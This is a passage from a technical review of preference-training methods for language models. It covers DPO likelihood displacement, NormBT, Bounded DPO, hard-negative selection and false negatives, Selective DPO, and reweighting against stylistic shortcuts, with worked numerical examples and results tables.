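where h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient with respect to w, which determines each training step, is

−(1 − P) · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the chosen response. The size of the gradient is therefore

(1 − P) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

or the prediction error times the distance between the two representations.

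Suppose the model is undecided about two pairs, so the error is 0.5 for both. If the distance is 10 in one pair and 1 in the other, the updates have sizes 5 and 0.5. The resulting changes in the score gap differ even more, because they depend on the square of the distance. A step with learning rate η changes the gap by η(1 − P)‖h⁺ − h⁻‖², which is 50η for the distant pair and 0.5η for the close one.

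This result is exact for the final layer. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show that the same two factors limit the update to the rest of the network if the representations change smoothly with its parameters. Among pairs with nearly the same error, they found that gradients still grew with distance. Of the four categories in RewardBench, reasoning had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. One RewardBench pair consists of two programs meant to find the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The wrong program differs from the correct one by a single letter, so it checks whether n, rather than its divisor j, is prime, and therefore always returns 1.

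A smaller update doesn't always mean the model learns less about content. In the small reward model with one content feature and one style feature, the pair (1, 2), which differs by 1 in content and 2 in style, has a distance of √5, about 2.24. The style-matched pair (1, 0) has a distance of 1. If the model's error is the same on both pairs, the (1, 2) pair moves the weights 2.24 times as far, but the content weight rises by the same amount in both cases, and all the extra movement is in the style weight. The model learns too little from the matched pair only if the network barely represents the difference in content, which is plausible when that difference is one letter in a program.

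### NormBT

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

μ / (‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats this weight as fixed, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the distance in the formula. If μ is 5.5, the pairs with distances of 10 and 1 get weights of 0.55 and 5.5, and both updates have size 2.75.

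Xie and colleagues trained two small language models as reward models on two preference datasets. These are the accuracies on the reasoning and Chat-Hard subsets of RewardBench:

| Base model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Chat-Hard, ordinary loss | Chat-Hard, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 40.4% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
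| Gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 78.3% | 78.7% |

The gain in reasoning also appeared across five training runs with different random seeds on half of the Unified-Feedback data, averaging 5.2 points. Most of the pairs that only NormBT ranked correctly had small distances, as the gradient analysis predicts. But gradient clipping, a standard cap on the size of each update, raised Gemma's reasoning score on Unified-Feedback to 78.0%, a gain about half as large as NormBT's. Part of NormBT's benefit may therefore come simply from avoiding very large updates. Chat-Hard scores stayed flat, so the method does not help with every kind of difficult pair.

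The effect on stylistic shortcuts was small. On RM-Bench, which tests the same answers in different styles, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 29.5% to 32.5%, still far below chance. Accuracy on Normal pairs rose from 59.5% to 60.7%, and on Easy pairs it fell from 84.6% to 83.8%. In the bell-curve model used earlier to relate these three scores, the content advantage grew from 0.24 to 0.27 and the style bonus shrank from 0.78 to 0.72, which is still more than twice the content advantage.

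This agrees with the small reward model, in which giving style-matched pairs more weight doesn't reduce an existing style weight. NormBT can slow the growth of the style weight by giving less weight to pairs like (1, 2), whose distance comes mostly from style. But it also gives less weight to style-reversed pairs whose responses look very different, and those pairs would lower the style weight.

The reweighting also makes label errors more harmful. If two responses say the same thing and have a distance of 0.1, the pair gets a weight of about 55 when μ is 5.5. Xie and colleagues left out pairs with identical ratings and warn that NormBT may amplify noise in datasets with many near-duplicates.

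### How DPO can make a good answer less likely

DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to response probabilities. The loss falls whenever the chosen response gains relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, other responses must then become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability.

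Suppose a policy has to say in one word whether it agrees with a statement, and a preference pair has "No" as the chosen response and "Never" as the rejected one. The policy computes a number for each word, called a logit, by multiplying its representation of the prompt by a vector for that word, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Let each vector have one entry for agreement and one for emphasis:

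- No: (−1, 0)
- Never: (−1, 1)
- Yes: (1, −1)

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0, −1). If the word vectors stay fixed, training moves the representation in that direction, toward less emphasis. This leaves the logit for "No" unchanged, lowers the one for "Never" and raises the one for "Yes" by the same amount:

| | At the start | After a move of 1 | After a move of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
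| No (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| DPO loss, with β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.598 |

The loss falls steadily while the policy switches from "No" to "Yes". Both responses in the pair give the same answer, so the difference between their vectors doesn't encode whether the answer is yes or no. "Yes" gains probability because it is the least emphatic word.

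Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. Some displacement was harmless: when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

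### Why similar responses fall together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition for when this happens. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. For a small DPO step, the changes in the two log-probabilities are proportional to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻ for the chosen response, and g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² for the rejected one.

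The chosen response becomes less likely when g⁺ · g⁻ is greater than ‖g⁺‖². If g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the changes are −0.6 for the chosen response and −2.4 for the rejected one. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between them grows by 1.8. The chosen response can't become less likely if the two gradients are equally long, but Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient.

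When the chosen and rejected sentences differ by one word, training can lower the probability of the words that follow it, even in the chosen sentence. For example, the chosen sentence might contain "Canberra, an inland city", and the rejected one might differ only in replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney". If the policy gives "inland" a probability of 0.9 after "Canberra, an" and 0.6 after "Sydney, an", raising the word's probability in the chosen sentence adds 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to its logit, in units of the step size, and lowering it in the rejected sentence subtracts 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the two contexts are similar enough for both changes to apply in each, the logit falls by 0.3, so "inland" becomes less likely even after "Canberra".

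Yuan and colleagues proved a general version for a simplified model, assuming that the shared words are more likely after the right word than after the wrong one. In the chosen response, the word that differs gains probability, the words before it keep the same probability, and the words after it lose probability. The losses across a long shared ending can therefore outweigh the gain from the right word. They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen label became more likely when it was just "Positive" or "Negative", but less likely when both responses continued with the same words, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. A rewriter that also changes the description to fit Sydney leaves fewer shared words after the mistake, which may reduce this effect.

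### A similarity score for displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H⁺ be the sum of the policy's internal representations over all positions in the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The CHES score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but uses representations instead of gradients. Razin and colleagues trained policies on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in sets with low scores. Edit distance did not predict displacement, probably because few pairs in this dataset differ by as little as one word.

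High-scoring pairs also tended to have longer rejected responses. Discarding these pairs would leave a dataset in which the chosen response is more often the longer one, which could teach the policy to prefer longer responses. The researchers therefore filtered the data with a length-normalized version of the score.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tests a filter based on CHES scores, which measure how similar a model's hidden embeddings of two responses are, in an experiment on safety. The policy generated two responses to each unsafe request. Refusals were labelled as better than compliance, and a reward model chose between responses of the same type. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Although the training was meant only to teach refusal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from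 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop.

Most of these pairs are not hard negatives in the strict sense, since one refusal may be as good as another. The experiment is strong evidence against training DPO on ambiguous pairs, but weaker evidence against training it on similar pairs where one response contains a real mistake. The filter would treat both kinds the same way, because its score measures similarity, not whether the label is right.

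### DPO-Positive and Bounded DPO

Pal and colleagues had noticed earlier in 2024 that DPO lowered the probability of chosen responses when the edit distance between the two responses was small. They proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss. With r⁺ and r⁻ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write the loss as

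−log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ − λ · max(0, −r⁺) ).

The penalty applies only when r⁺ is negative, meaning the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. In the last column of the "No" and "Never" example, r⁺ is −0.074 and r⁻ is −0.274. With λ = 5, the number inside σ falls from 0.2 to −0.172. The loss is then 0.783, which is higher than at the start, so training would no longer favour this outcome.

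Cho and colleagues object that the policy can satisfy the DPO-Positive loss by keeping the chosen response at its original probability and reducing the rejected one's to zero. In their test with four prompts and four possible responses to each, DPO-Positive hardly raised the chosen response's probability for one prompt, and some responses outside the pairs became more probable. They also criticize the common alternative of adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the chosen response to the DPO loss. At typical settings, this term affects the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so the policy can move far from the reference model.

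Their own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from making the rejected response less likely. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture,

π_mix(y⁻|x) = λ · π(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y⁻|x),

where λ is now a number between 0 and 1. Even if the policy never gives the rejected response, the mixture stays at (1 − λ) times the reference probability. To lower the loss further, training has to raise the chosen response.

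For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss falls at every step, the probability of the chosen response never drops below (1 − λ) times its original value. With λ = 0.5, the probability of "No" could still halve from 0.60 to 0.30, but it could not fall to the 0.29 in the example. The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

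The table gives scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and accuracy on grade-school maths problems for Qwen2.5 models:

| Model and test | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO plus fine-tuning | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, IFEval | 25.25 | 26.46 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| 7B, IFEval | 72.73 | 72.46 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| 0.5B, GSM8K | 27.45% | 29.04% | 26.91% | 29.95% |

Bounded DPO did best in all three tests, but its lead over the second-best method was always less than one point, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. They used ordinary preference datasets, so the results do not show how well the method works when the pairs are nearly alike.

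### What later work found

Later studies confirmed that displacement is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses also fell on test data, and *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that process both images and text. Displacement can occur even when the responses within each pair are dissimilar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that this may happen because an update from one pair can affect similar responses in other pairs.

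According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), Ren and Sutherland's work on the "squeezing effect" suggests that DPO moves probability from most responses to the one the policy is most confident about, apart from the rejected response. If the rejected answer to a question about Australia's capital is "Sydney", this helps when the policy's next choice is "Canberra", but when it is "Melbourne", training replaces one mistake with another.

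In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain why DPO can lower the probability of even preferred responses. DPO is meant to penalize moving away from the reference model, but its loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. With this narrower penalty, the best policy cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original value, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

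They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass and 34.7% after four. With SquaredPO, a loss that strengthens the pull toward the reference model as a response becomes less likely, the figure after four passes was 51.0%. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. DPO did as well as SquaredPO after a single pass, so the results favour SquaredPO only for longer training.

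*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that learning a broad skill, such as following instructions in general, can require the chosen response's probability to fall, because the policy has to spread its probability over more answers, including good ones outside the dataset. Preventing the fall also doesn't prevent all harm. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an added fine-tuning term kept the chosen responses' implicit reward close to zero, but the policy still lost ability on some tasks. The paper does not identify the cause.

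Another approach is to stop using DPO on close pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, first apply DPO to pairs with clearly different ratings and then fine-tune the policy on only the chosen responses from the remaining pairs. With Llama-3-8B, their method, MixDPO, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 9.37% to 14.42%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The results also depended heavily on the cutoff for close pairs. Treating about half the pairs as close, instead of roughly a tenth, gave an AlpacaEval win rate of only 3.80%.

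Fine-tuning on the chosen response avoids displacement because it doesn't use the rejected one. The policy would learn from the Canberra sentence but not from its contrast with Sydney, which was the reason for including a hard negative.

### Separate reward models and DPO

A separate reward model does not have this problem because its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so lowering the scores of both the Canberra and the Sydney sentence doesn't move probability to Melbourne. If developers then use the reward model for reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers and the reward model scores them. If "Melbourne" becomes more common, a low score will make it less likely again. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such correction for answers outside its pairs.

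Weak updates are a problem for both methods, however. DPO's gradient has size β(1 − P)‖g⁺ − g⁻‖, which also shrinks as the two responses become more alike. If a reward model has barely learned to rank the Canberra sentence above the Sydney one, training on its rewards will do little to shift the policy toward the Canberra sentence.

The two methods can also learn different things from the same pairs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate. Training the implicit reward models had raised the probability of particular words and sometimes lowered the probability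 of others with the same meaning.

On ordinary chat data the difference was much smaller, and implicit rewards did as well or better when the test moved to a new subject, such as from chat to maths. DPO-trained models also did better than ordinary reward models on RM-Bench, so depending on particular words is different from preferring length or formatting. But the paraphrase result suggests that when a pair differs in one word, DPO may teach a policy to avoid that wording of the mistake but not the same mistake in other words.

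## Mislabelled pairs and pairs beyond the model's ability

DPO can mishandle a pair of similar responses even when the label is right. Searching for hard negatives also makes wrong labels more common.

### How harder selection adds false negatives

Suppose a checker, such as a judge model or an answer-matching program, is wrong about 5% of acceptable answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are acceptable, it marks 5 acceptable answers and 855 wrong ones as wrong, so about 0.6% of the negatives are false. If 800 of the 1,000 are acceptable, it marks 40 acceptable answers and 190 wrong ones as wrong, and about 17% of the negatives are false. In general, if a is the acceptable share of the candidates, the false share of the negatives is

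0.05a / (0.05a + 0.95(1 − a)),

which reaches one half when a is 95%. The checker is equally accurate throughout, and only the pool of candidates changes. A pool with many acceptable answers is what developers get when they sample from a strong policy on an easy question, or keep only candidates that resemble the chosen response.

Picking the hardest of the remaining answers makes the problem worse. If 13 of a policy's 16 answers are acceptable, this checker has a 49% chance of marking at least one of them as wrong. Choosing at random among the answers marked wrong would produce a false negative about 15% of the time, but choosing the one with the highest reward score would do so up to 49% of the time, because acceptable answers tend to score highest.

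The effect of false negatives on a reward model depends on whether the checker's mistakes are related to style. Random mistakes are much like the evenly labelled ties in the small reward model, which don't create a preference for style. But a program that expects a single word may reject "Canberra, in the ACT" and accept "Canberra". The chosen response then always has the expected format, and the reward model learns to prefer that format. With DPO, the policy also learns to avoid a correct answer.

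Researchers who build search systems face the same problem. They train a network to place a query close to relevant passages and far from others, but nobody has labelled every relevant passage. *ARHN* (2026) notes that false negatives, which are relevant passages labelled as negatives, produce conflicting gradients that can push the network away from useful content. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports one case where handling false negatives raised a system's score on Natural Questions from 81.9 to 84.1. A common remedy is to have a slower, more accurate model check each hard negative before training.

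Preference data contains many errors even without a search for hard negatives. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy.

### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that correctly labelled pairs can also do harm if they are too difficult for the model. They first tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which the policy's implicit reward gap stayed above 0.4. Policies learned the pairs in a very similar order across 40 runs with four models and different training data.

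Recording this step for every pair would be expensive, so their method, Selective DPO, uses held-out loss instead:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train a DPO model on each.
2. Use each model to compute the loss on the half it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Discard the pairs with the highest losses, which was half the data in the main experiments.
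5. Train a new policy on the rest, from easy to difficult.

For each of the four models, average held-out loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the average learning step.

The researchers then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla-7k. Including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average. The easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into the sorted data prevented the decline.

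The researchers tested whether wrong labels were to blame by swapping the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs. Performance still fell, and they concluded that mislabelling was not the main cause. The test does rule out the possibility that most of these labels were wrong. But if 30% were wrong, swapping every label would correct that 30% and make the other 70% wrong. Swapping also can't fix a pair whose responses are equally good. The researchers ran this test on Argilla-7k, the cleaner dataset, although the decline was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs.

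In a second, more informative test on UltraFeedback, they swapped only the labels that the reward model ArmoRM marked as wrong, and ordinary DPO's win rates rose by less than one percentage point. This supports their conclusion to the extent that ArmoRM correctly identifies wrong labels.

Their own explanation is that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of Argilla-7k, adding the easiest pairs first, and fitted a curve to the win rates. The best share was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. A 7B model also did slightly worse when a 3B model ranked the pairs by difficulty than when it ranked them itself. These results suggest that a pair can be too difficult for one model but useful to another.

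### What the difficult pairs contain

Held-out loss does not measure whether the rejected response is a likely mistake. Gao and colleagues show three pairs from each of three difficulty levels, as ranked by a Mistral model on Argilla-7k. In the easiest pairs, the chosen responses are plain and the rejected ones are full of stage directions such as "\*giggle\*", so a policy could rank them by style alone. The pairs of medium difficulty include adding two large numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. These are the closest to hard negatives in the sense used here, because telling the answers apart takes a skill the model may lack.

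The style is reversed in the most difficult pairs. One prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen one is a gushing paragraph about passports and ticket money. Gao and colleagues describe the most difficult examples as probably mislabelled, which is in tension with their conclusion about label errors. Nine pairs are too few to show how common each type is, but they fit the three causes of high held-out loss described earlier: missing knowledge, swapped labels and a conflict with a stylistic shortcut.

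Discarding difficult pairs can strengthen a shortcut. Suppose the longer response is chosen in 60% of pairs, and difficulty is measured by the loss of models that score responses by length alone. If the filter kept the easiest half of the data, the longer response would be the chosen one in every remaining pair. Real models use more than length, so the effect would be weaker, but the filter still tends to remove the style-reversed pairs that could correct the bias.

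Selective DPO may also remove pairs from which a model would learn content. All four models scored lower on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B's accuracy was 14.5% instead of 30.4%. The researchers attribute this partly to the missing maths pairs and partly to format, since the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%.

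### Whether the judges favoured easy data

On AlpacaEval, Selective DPO's raw win rate was higher than ordinary DPO's by 16.4 points with Mistral-7B and 9.8 points with Llama-3-8B. These are the paper's headline gains of "9–16%". Adjusting for length reduced them to 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer responses. They also took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings could account for part of the gain.

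ArmoRM judged the experiments on difficulty and model size, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval answers. Both strongly preferred bold text in the formatting tests described earlier. If a judge has the same stylistic bias as the training data, removing pairs that go against that bias will raise the judge's scores whether or not the answers get better.

Pang and colleagues, whose own method competes with Selective DPO, repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

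| Study and starting model | Length-controlled: DPO | Length-controlled: Selective DPO | Raw: DPO | Raw: Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 15.1% | 27.1% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 18.2% | 24.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Pang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 5.14% | 3.91% | 4.72% | 5.47% |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 9.37% | 8.85% | 16.77% | 30.43% |
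| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.53% | 3.25% | 20.25% | 1.12% |

For Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, as would happen if the answers got longer but not better. The collapse in the last row is so large that the training run may have failed. The rerun casts doubt on how much of the gain reflects better answers, but it doesn't refute the original result.

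### Selecting the smallest reward gaps

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) selected data from the opposite end of nearly the same scale. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap between chosen and rejected responses. These pairs have the highest DPO loss, because the loss rises as the gap shrinks. They computed the gaps with a separate Llama 3 model already trained with DPO.

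Their theoretical argument that pairs with a gap near zero produce the strongest updates applies only if the gap is never negative. A negative gap makes the factor 1 − P in the gradient even larger, and the method picks those pairs first, although the researchers call negative gaps undesirable. Some of the selected pairs may therefore have wrong labels.

They trained reward models built on Gemma-2-2b-it and tested them on RewardBench:

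| Dataset | Chat-Hard: random 10% | Chat-Hard: smallest gaps | Chat-Hard: all data | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: smallest gaps | Reasoning: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 51.55% | 63.42% | 60.39% | 55.92% | 55.31% | 56.24% |
| Skywork | 64.25% | 77.85% | 68.85% | 63.39% | 61.38% | 83.50% |
| UltraFeedback | 59.83% | 64.25% | 60.29% | 68.86% | 69.04% | 70.56% |
| RLHFlow | 69.38% | 70.98% | 71.27% | 75.58% | 69.85% | 77.23% |

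Training on the selected pairs gave better Chat-Hard results than training on a random 10% for all four datasets, and better results than training on the full data for three. On reasoning, the selected pairs did worse than the full data for all four datasets and worse than random pairs for three. Some of the decline could come from losing a shortcut, since the format of the final answer reveals the label in many of RewardBench's maths pairs. The study doesn't separate that from a loss of ability.

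Qi and colleagues also trained an 8B policy with DPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher with the selected pairs than with random ones. Length explains part of the benefit for reward models. On Skywork, choosing the longest 10% of pairs raised overall RewardBench accuracy from 71.9% to 73.0%, while choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps raised it to 75.9%.

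### How both results can hold

Gao and colleagues measured difficulty with models trained on half of the dataset, so a high loss could mean that a pair contradicted the patterns in that dataset. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, and a pair that was difficult for that model could still be easy for the policy in training. They also started their DPO runs from a different and more thoroughly fine-tuned model, which may have been able to use more difficult pairs.

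The two studies also make different comparisons. Gao and colleagues asked whether adding the difficult half to the easy half helps, while Qi and colleagues asked which 10% of pairs is best. Informative difficult pairs can win the second comparison even if many other difficult pairs are harmful. Qi and colleagues include Selective DPO as a baseline, but they describe it as selecting for a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, so their tables do not directly test the held-out-loss procedure.

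Qi and colleagues' data also suggest a limit to the benefit of selecting difficult pairs. On SHP, training on the most difficult 5% of pairs gave an overall accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the most difficult 10% and 71.1% for the most difficult 15%. The smaller amount of data could explain some of the drop, but so could a concentration of bad pairs among the most difficult ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence for the middle of the range in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They estimated each pair's influence as the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient on a validation set. A high value means that training on the pair should also lower the validation loss. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued DPO training on each group separately.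 The loss on test data rose with the low-influence group, fell and then rose with the high-influence group, a sign of overfitting, and fell steadily only with the middle group.

Calculating a pair's influence takes a lot of compute, so the researchers approximated it with two measures that take less, one of which was the implicit reward gap under the model in training. They kept pairs in the middle range of both. Llama-3.1-8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against the model before DPO was 78.4% after training on all the data, 75.9% on a random 64% of it, and 87.1% on the selected 64%. The selections also overlapped less between model families than within one, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. However, the validation pairs also came from UltraFeedback, so a pair that teaches a shortcut common to the whole dataset could still look valuable.

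### Recommendations and images

Online shops have an especially severe false-negative problem. A recommendation system learns to rank the product a customer chose next above other products, but the customer may never have seen those. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, compared ways of picking the rejected product for DPO. The score, NDCG@5, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right product is near the top of a list of five:

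| Rejected product | NDCG@5 on toys and games |
|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 0.0495 |
| Random | 0.0491 |
| Highest-scoring product other than the right one (argmax) | 0.0497 |
| Random choice from the 50 highest-scoring (top-K) | 0.0521 |

If the highest-scoring product is one the customer would have liked, argmax selection penalises it every time, whereas sampling from the top 50 picks it only 2% of the time. Huang and colleagues give this explanation, which fits their finding that sampling from the top 50 worked better than sampling from the top 10, 20 or 100. Sampling also gives the model more varied negatives, which could help even without false negatives. The negatives were still quite hard at the best setting, since 50 products are only 0.4% of the catalogue.

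Choosing wrong images only for their similarity to the right one did not reliably reduce errors. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a description a higher probability with the right image than with three wrong ones. They compared random images, images similar to the right one, and images chosen by their method, MISP-DPO, to be informative, different from the right image and different from each other. On a test of whether answers mention things that aren't in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had error rates of 16.7% with random images, 19.8% with similar ones and 13.5% with those chosen by MISP-DPO. The 7B model's rates were 16.7%, 12.5% and 11.5%, in the same order.

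Similar images did worse than random ones for the smaller model but better for the larger one. This pattern is consistent with a limit on capacity, but the test has only 96 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about one percentage point. Li and colleagues argue that training on one kind of negative teaches a model to avoid only one kind of error. In a study of charts, *Learning More from Less* (2026) dropped the pairs of original and altered charts that looked most alike as a precaution.

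### Choosing negatives in practice

The safest approach is to verify that a response is wrong before considering how hard it is. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which trains a model to choose strategies for making documents more visible in AI search results, does this with repeated measurements. It discards every alternative that is not significantly worse than the chosen one in a statistical test, then picks the most similar of the rest. For text, a second checker can verify that the response is wrong. If each checker has a 5% error rate, their mistakes are independent, and an answer counts as wrong only when both mark it wrong, the share of false negatives in the 80% example falls from 17% to about 1%. Two models with the same stylistic biases would not make independent mistakes.

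Sampling from several hard verified negatives is a better default than always taking the hardest. Developers should measure difficulty on the model they are training and remeasure it as the model improves. They should also check whether filtering for difficulty has removed most of the pairs in which style favours the wrong answer.

A policy that never names Canberra in 16 attempts probably needs to learn the fact from ordinary training first. If it names Canberra 15 times out of 16, it has little left to learn from the pair, and about 44% of the answers marked wrong by the checker with a 5% error rate would be right. The best source of hard negatives is questions that the policy answers correctly at a rate between these extremes.

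## Other remedies, and whether a new shortcut replaces the old one

Developers can also keep their existing negatives and change how much each pair counts in training, add a penalty to the loss, or edit the reward model after training. These remedies avoid the false negatives that come from searching for hard negatives, but most require a list of the stylistic features to correct.

### Giving less weight to suspect pairs

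Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, give less weight to pairs whose ranking depends on how the chosen response is presented. Before training, fixed rules produce plainer versions of each chosen response, for example by removing headings, flattery or repeated sentences. The rejected response stays as it was. During training, the current reward model scores all the versions, and the pair's sensitivity is

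s = average of |m − m′| + μ · (share of versions with m′ < 0),

where m is the original score gap, m′ is the gap after the rewording, and μ is an extra penalty for reversing the ranking. The method then multiplies the pair's Bradley-Terry loss by max(0.1, 1 − s). If a response about Canberra leads its negative by 0.6, and by only 0.2 without its bold text, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

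With a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy on Normal pairs also rose, from 74.4% to 78.2%, which suggests better judgement of content. Accuracy on Easy pairs hardly changed. With Qwen3-8B, the Hard score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, the 4B model's Hard score was 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

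DynaCF gives less weight to doubtful pairs, which can be the same difficult pairs that hard-negative methods add. Take the small reward model with a content weight of 0.5 and a style weight of 0.4, and a style-matched pair in which both responses have two formatting devices. The score gap is 0.5. Removing the formatting from the chosen response alone changes the gap to −0.3, so the sensitivity is at least 0.8 and the pair's weight is at most 0.2. A pair with an easy, unformatted negative gets a weight of 0.2, because the same edit lowers its gap from 1.3 to 0.5 without changing the sign. DynaCF therefore gives the matched pair no more weight than the easy one, although only the easy one rewards formatting. Rewording both responses would avoid this, and Liu and colleagues suggest probing both sides in future work.

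They also tried training on the reworded pairs instead of using them only to set weights. Overall RM-Bench accuracy fell from 73.1% to 72.6%, or to 71.8% when the new pairs were given more weight. Many of these pairs would be style-reversed, so this is mild evidence against adding such pairs. But the rules may have damaged some answers, and the overall score doesn't measure how much the model relied on style.

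### Penalising several shortcuts at once

PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, changes the loss to

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

K lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the two responses have similar stylistic features. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the score and each feature, computed over a batch of responses. The features include length, variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is an odd choice, since a reward model should give helpful answers higher scores.

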